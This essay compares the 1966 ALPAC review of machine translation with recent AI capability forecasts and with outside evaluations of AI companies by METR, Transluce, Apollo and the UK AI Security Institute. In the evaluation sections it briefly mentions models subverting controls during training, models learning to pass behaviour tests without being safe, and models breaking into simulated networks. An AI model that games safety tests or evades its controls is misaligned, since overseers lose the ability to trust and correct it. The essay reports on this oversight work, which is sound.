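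Bar-Hillel had argued that a translating machine would need a "universal encyclopedia". He could not imagine anyone supplying one, and nobody did. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from being trained to predict a very large body of text. Knowing which objects fit inside which others helps a program predict how a story will continue, so it can learn such facts without anyone listing them. Bar-Hillel had left learning machines out of his survey and never considered this possibility.

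Current systems would still fail another of his tests. He said he could find, within a week, a printed Russian sentence that a given program would get wrong. In Popov and colleagues' study, experts needed only minutes to find several errors in a typical machine-translated passage, but they found errors in the human translation too.

ALPAC was right that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, unless we count the rough output that satisfied scientists at Oak Ridge. It was also right that the prospect was not "predictable", since nobody in 1966 foresaw the date or the method. The committee was less accurate about how progress would come. It described compiling a concordance or a superficial grammar as the first of 10,000 steps towards understanding natural language, but translation programs eventually became good without anyone completing most of those steps.

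Yngve's forecast has held up best. He agreed with Pierce that machine translation was useless without post-editing and probably uneconomical with it, but he expected advances in computers to make it economical if it was possible at all. However, a forecast that something will happen "some day" can never be proved wrong. Yngve deserves more credit for refusing to guess a date while researchers still lacked basic knowledge. This was honest, but it didn't help a sponsor decide how much to spend in 1966.

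### What researchers predicted after 2016

Later forecasts of machine translation were much more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers, who predicted that AI would outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. How accurate this forecast was depends on which humans the machines are compared with. Microsoft's system beat non-professional translators on Chinese news in 2018, six years early. Machines beat professionals in at most four of eleven language pairs in 2024 and in nine of fifteen in 2025, so by that standard the forecast was about a year too optimistic.

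*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a later median forecast from a 2019 survey: a 50 percent chance of human-level translation within ten years, or by 2029. But only nine people answered this question, and their answers ranged from one year to 200.

These researchers had a much easier forecast to make than Dostert, who based his on one demonstration. By 2016 Google had a working neural system, and WMT had tested competing systems every year for a decade, so they were forecasting the last part of a development they could measure.

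They did less well on some other abilities. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026, but language models could write competent ones several years earlier. Their answers about the distant future also depended on the question. They gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, but the same chance of automating all human jobs only within 120 years. Slow adoption could explain some of that gap, but 75 years is a long time for employers to keep using people for work that machines do better. The respondents had probably not thought through how the two questions were related.

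### Forecasters who expected too little

Since 2021, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, whereas Dostert overestimated it. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Google's model Minerva scored about 50 percent.

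Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, but accounts differ on who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) singles out the superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, who took part through the company Hypermind. It says the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus and Steinhardt himself did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says AI experts did even worse than the professional forecasters.

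A METR researcher described a similar miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). In January 2026, the best model's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for recent acceleration, the researcher predicted 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15. In February, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The researcher raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, but doubted that METR could create tasks hard enough to check it.

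In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel answered a similar question in April and May, about the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, only 18 minutes short of the forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

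Underestimates like these are likely when forecasters extend a steady trend and progress then speeds up. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures of AI ability, starting around the time developers introduced models that reason before answering. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working under such limits.

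Businesses have overestimated how fast AI would reduce their staffing, even though forecasters have recently underestimated how fast the models improve. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents to a 2025 business survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount. Only 14 percent of respondents a year later said that it had, but 39 percent expected reductions over the following year.

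### Forecasts of general AI

Nobody will be able to score the more ambitious forecasts for years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under its definition, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

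The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047. The experts put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance on 2065 or earlier.

It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not, because that date leaves out the 20 percent chance that it won't arrive this century. Including it, the probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. (This is a rough calculation, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

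The panel was also predicting its own future opinion, which could lag behind the technology. This kind of question is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on the same panel, after readers found an error in how it presented one such question.

People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

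The history of machine translation is a reason to distrust such optimism, since Dostert and IBM also believed in what they were building and wanted support for it. People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company. But Anthropic's staff see new models before others do and use them heavily. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The staff may, however, be generalising from work that suits AI unusually well.

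"Nobel-level" is also vague enough to cause disputes in 2030. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the AI-written proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP might not count, even though the conjecture had been open since 1979.

Comparing forecasts made years apart shows whether a goal is getting closer. Dostert in 1954 and Macdonald in 1967 both thought machine translation was at most five years away, so by its supporters' own estimates, the goal was no closer after thirteen years.

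Forecasts of AI have been less consistent, but the predicted dates have recently moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. He uses "automated coding" to mean the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that his estimates for AGI moved later during 2025 before moving earlier again. The exact date in a forecast that shifts this much within a few months is not very reliable.

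### What falling loss can predict

Researchers also look for measurements that might show where AI is heading. One is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. If the model gave the *i*-th piece of the text a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it, then over *N* pieces the loss is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Raising *e* to the power of L gives the perplexity, which is Jelinek's measure of difficulty as a number of equally likely choices.

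In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on internal code it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and has fallen by about 14 percent a year since.

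Loss alone is a poor guide to a model's ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 4 minutes to 6 hours, and a forecast based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that increase.

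The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the acceleration itself may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test data were limited, and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which affects the score.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Comparable figures from other companies would help to test this, because a backlog at OpenAI would not make their models improve faster. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

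### Is machine translation a good precedent?

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly can cite machine translation as a warning. Its makers repeatedly promised too much, and after computers began producing usable translations, the technology took decades to spread beyond a few organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that even if AI's abilities improve quickly, its economic effects will take decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly. The McKinsey figures on headcount fit that view.

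But current AI differs from the 1954 system in obvious ways. Garvin's program had 250 dictionary entries and could only translate, while current models also write software and prove theorems. More than a billion people use AI, and some of its benefits have held up in controlled tests. METR, for example, found that people with a newer model worked about 1.8 times as fast on one task as people with an older one.

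Some of these differences don't matter for forecasting what AI will be able to do. The number of users shows that the models are useful now, but not when they will reach the next milestone. Oak Ridge's scientists were happy with Georgetown's translations in the 1960s, but this did not make the program much better.

A more important difference is how the systems improve. Adding words to the 1954 program made its codes conflict, so every extension created more work for linguists. Developers of current models can often improve them with more data, more computing power or better training, and they have done so for years. Forecasters can also measure progress on tasks the models have not seen. These are good reasons to take today's extrapolated trends more seriously than Dostert's estimate of a hundred rules.

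Machine translation is also a biased choice of precedent, because it is famous for having disappointed people. Using it in 2021 to discount predictions about AI would have made the forecasts on MATH even worse, but would have improved the predictions about jobs.

Bar-Hillel's warning that the last undecided words in a sentence would take the most work still applies to forecasts of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a few difficult occupations could delay the arrival of AGI by many years. A forecast that AI will transform some occupations does not depend on the most difficult ones.

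### Who pays

The number of users matters much more for forecasts of funding. Machine translation had few paying customers, and most of the American money came from a handful of government agencies. Three of them asked for ALPAC's advice, so one unfavourable report could discourage most potential sponsors at once. The possible savings were also small. ALPAC noted that the $20 million spent on research was more than the government paid for translation in a year, and thought it unreasonable "to spend extravagantly on a relatively small business". Investors in general AI hope to earn money from a large part of the economy, so they can justify spending far more.

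The largest cloud companies are borrowing part of the money they spend on AI. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Bank of England had warned of growing financial risks from this borrowing. The companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. After adjusting for inflation, that is well over a thousand times what the American government spent on machine translation and related work in ten years. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

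No single committee could cut off this funding the way ALPAC helped cut off funding for machine translation, but many investors could lose confidence at the same time. This might happen even while the models kept improving, for example if competition kept prices too low to repay the debt. A crash would therefore be weak evidence that the technology had failed, but it could still slow progress, because companies with less money would train fewer large models. Extending the recent trends in loss or time horizons into the 2030s also assumes that the funding will continue.

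## Outside reviews of AI and what governments do with them

Three government agencies asked for ALPAC's advice because they had to decide whether to keep funding research. Outside reviewers of AI now mostly assess how capable or dangerous the latest models are. In October 2026, six staff of METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with software developers, began working at Anthropic with access much like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers work by assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

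The British government also tests models itself, through the UK AI Security Institute. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes the research for governments without recommending policies. Its second edition appeared in February 2026.

| | ALPAC | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | UK AI Security Institute | International AI Safety Report |
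|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Three agencies that funded the research | Anthropic | OpenAI | British government | Governments, after a summit in 2023 |
| Question | How to support research on machine translation | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models misbehave, and whether OpenAI would notice | What models can do, such as break into networks | What research shows about general-purpose AI |
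| Reviewers' interests | Two had left the field | Unpaid, with social ties to AI companies | Transluce is unpaid; OpenAI approves its staff | Public employees who need companies' cooperation | Experts from many countries, some with views on regulation |
| Access | Translations, prices, witnesses | Internal data and staff | Selected models, tests and staff | Models with safeguards off | Mostly published research |
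| Own tests | Yes | Mostly analysed Anthropic's data | Planned | Yes | No |
| Funding afterwards | Little American money for some twenty years | No direct effect | Too early to tell | No direct effect | No direct effect |

### Buyers and makers

ALPAC's sponsors were paying for machine translation research, so either answer was useful to them. If machine translation was hopeless, they could save money, and if it was promising, they could get more Russian papers read, though some officials presumably hoped to see their past grants vindicated. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, make the models that their reviewers examine, and both would rather hear that the models are safe.

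Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can study the private material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic thinks they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

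Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture falls short of that. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet.

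METR took no payment for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, apart from free use of the models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) still argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

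Under a similarly strict standard, Hays and Oettinger might have had to withdraw from ALPAC because they had worked on machine translation themselves. Experts in a small field usually know the people who build the technology.

The embedded evaluators' lack of authority is a more serious problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. There are also few evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or little more than half a year's work for one person.

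METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May METR (2026) found that the company's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both the original and updated versions of its own review. In November METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). OpenAI extended its monitoring of internal AI agents after METR tested it, according to the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

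### Access and the right to publish

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The October 2026 terms give Anthropic no veto but still let it require narrow redactions, which *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes as covering certain sensitive findings.

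Three weeks after that announcement, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR had begun the study in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". So a company that redacts only what it considers confidential may still remove most of the important evidence.

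A British parliamentary committee tried to see the redacted evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". ALPAC, by contrast, printed its prices, formula and test results, so anyone can still discover that it compared a price for English words with prices for Russian ones. If METR made a similar mistake with the redacted evidence, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can find it. METR also writes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have chosen a different one.

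But Anthropic has a serious reason for the secrecy. It says the redacted details could help other developers speed up, and faster AI development is one of the things METR was there to worry about. One compromise is to show the complete evidence to a small group with some authority over the company. OpenAI has agreed to a version of this in its pilot with Transluce, a nonprofit that will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms:

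- Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning.
- OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
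- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings and can hear disputes.

The restriction on internal models matters because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Transluce could find a problem in one of these models and be unable to warn the public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI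 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

One of the pilots has already led to a public dispute. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, evaluation and internal use. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent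 Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement, but the scope Apollo described in November was much broader than one part of one model's training. The public might not have heard of the disagreement if Apollo had not secured the right to explain the limits of its work.

Reviewers who run their own tests depend less on what a company chooses to show them. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. As in Carroll's experiment, the makers had not chosen the test material. The network was well protected and had no weakness planted for the models to find. But nobody was actively defending it, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave them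 extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show how often the models would succeed against an actively defended network, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using the models this way.

### How a review could prevent overreaction

After 1966 many people believed that machine translation had failed for good, although ALPAC had not written that. A committee can make some misreadings of its report harder, though it cannot control how people use it.

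An outside review should state in its conclusion the question it answered. ALPAC explained in its preface that it was judging practical benefits to American agencies. But its best-known sentence, that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", does not mention those agencies, Russian or the prices of 1964. People in other countries could therefore repeat it as a verdict on the whole technology.

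Reporting only whether a number has reached a threshold can also hide how close it is, and so make it sound reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

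Dating the findings would have helped less in 1966 than it does now. Machine translation was improving slowly then, judging by Sinaiko's comparison of systems from 1964 and 1971, while AI models now change much faster. No model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network. METR's phrase "July 15th models" is clumsy but useful, because METR published the review almost four months after that date.

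Reviewers need more than careful wording to distinguish "not now" from "not ever." ALPAC conceded that a sudden success was possible, but it could also have used its own prices to state what would change its mind. Unedited machine output saved $13.97 per thousand words, and readers' time cost $10 an hour. For a document with *N* readers, the machine was therefore cheaper if each reader lost less than 13.97 ÷ (10 × *N*) hours per thousand words.

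With 175 readers, that is about 0.008 hours, or 10 percent of the 0.08 hours it took to read a human translation. With 50 readers, it is 35 percent. ALPAC could have advised the agencies to reconsider machine translation for widely read documents once the output took less than 10 percent longer to read than a human translation. Anyone could have tested this in 1971 or 1981. The machine translations that Orr and Small gave to physics students already met the standard for documents with 50 readers, because the students took only about 27 percent longer to read them, although they also made more mistakes.

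ALPAC distinguished the value of a product from the value of research. It recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce supplied a budget, but nobody funded the programme. An agency can save money immediately by ending a project, but it must find money to start a new one. The committee might have done better to propose moving a stated share of the existing budget to this research, though the CIA wanted translations and had little reason to pay for linguistics.

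Reviewers of AI also need to judge separately whether a model is useful, whether the research is worth funding, and whether the model is dangerous. If a model doesn't save office workers any time in a trial, the trial's sponsors still have to ask the other two questions.

Finally, a review should set a date for the next one. ALPAC set none, and in 1984 Margaret King asked when the next ALPAC report was due. A second review in 1971 would probably have reached the same verdict. One in the late 1970s would have found Météo translating Canada's weather bulletins and Systran in use at the European Commission, and might have encouraged American sponsors to look for similar uses. Such a review need not have cost much, since Carroll's method required only 36 sentences to score a translation.

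### Objections

Repeated reviews of AI cost more than a few readings of 36 sentences. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their partnership. ALPAC cost $59,000, or roughly $600,000 in today's money. That was about 0.3 percent of the $20 million spent on the work it reviewed, and a large AI company can easily afford that share of its research budget. Cost is a bigger problem for a nonprofit that refuses the company's money, or for a small country that wants its own tests.

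A review date also achieves little if the company can refuse to let the reviewers back in or give them less access the second time. Reviewers who know this may avoid findings that would annoy the company. METR's disagreements with Anthropic suggest that this risk has not silenced METR so far, but any disagreements reviewers chose not to publish would be hard to detect. ALPAC had less to fear because the agencies it advised could obtain translations whether or not the developers liked its findings.

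Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit AI companies for the risk that humans lose control of AI. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to check it, and she writes that this field has neither. If a model does well on a company's tests for good behaviour, it may only have learned in training how to pass them. She therefore thinks evidence about risk should be public, so that many researchers can help develop standards and the public doesn't have to rely on the private judgement of a few.

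This is a good argument against treating METR's conclusions as certified facts, but a weaker one against giving reviewers access, because they can help develop the missing methods. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company that is discussing evaluations with Anthropic, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests also help when findings go out of date within months, because someone can run the same test on the next model. The tests eventually become too easy, as METR's did, but that also shows that the models have improved.

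Large written reviews are slow. Pierce submitted ALPAC's report fifteen months before the Academy published it, and a similar delay today would make much of an AI review obsolete. The International AI Safety Report published two short updates in late 2025, between its first and second editions, because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to stay current.

### Acting before the evidence is in

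Governments have to make decisions about AI while experts still disagree about it. Bengio and his co-authors call this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may choose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be unprepared for serious harm.

The European Union has delayed some AI rules and added others. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and many of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment moved the starting dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people,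 a harm that legislators could recognise without a technical standard. That ban began on 2 December 2026.

International steps have been less specific. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the United States, AI companies have pledged to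 work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed.

People who want governments to act early can point to the UK institute's results. If models go from beating a weakly defended network to beating a hardened one within eight months, a law that takes two years to write will arrive several generations of models too late. Voluntary access is also a fragile basis for oversight, as the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI suggests. Even Anthropic wants legislation. According to White's letter, Amodei has proposed principles for it, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Such a limit might protect the public, but it could also protect a company that is already ahead.

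The case for waiting is that no one can measure much yet. If legislators write today's tests into law, companies may have to keep passing them after they no longer detect the danger. Mistaken policies can also last a long time. ALPAC was only an advisory committee, yet its report discouraged American funding of machine translation for some twenty years, and a law is usually harder to reverse than advice.

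At worst, ALPAC probably delayed some modest translation systems. If a government waits too long to act on AI models that can break into well-protected networks, the damage could be much greater and harder to repair. ALPAC is therefore a poor guide to how much risk to accept, though it shows how long people can keep citing an old verdict.

Governments have good reason to act early on measures that produce evidence and are easy to undo, such as a legal right of access for reviewers, duties to report serious incidents, and public money for independent tests. Limits on how companies build AI need stronger evidence or a more urgent danger, and giving them an expiry date would force legislators to re-examine the evidence. Access rights also carry a risk, since every additional person who sees a company's secrets could leak them, but a government can restrict who sees what without leaving the decision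 to the company.

Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, about a week before the first postponed European duties begin. METR needed eleven weeks for one question at one company, and Apollo planned to spend four months on another. If governments want findings like these for the negotiations, reviewers will need access by the middle of 2027.
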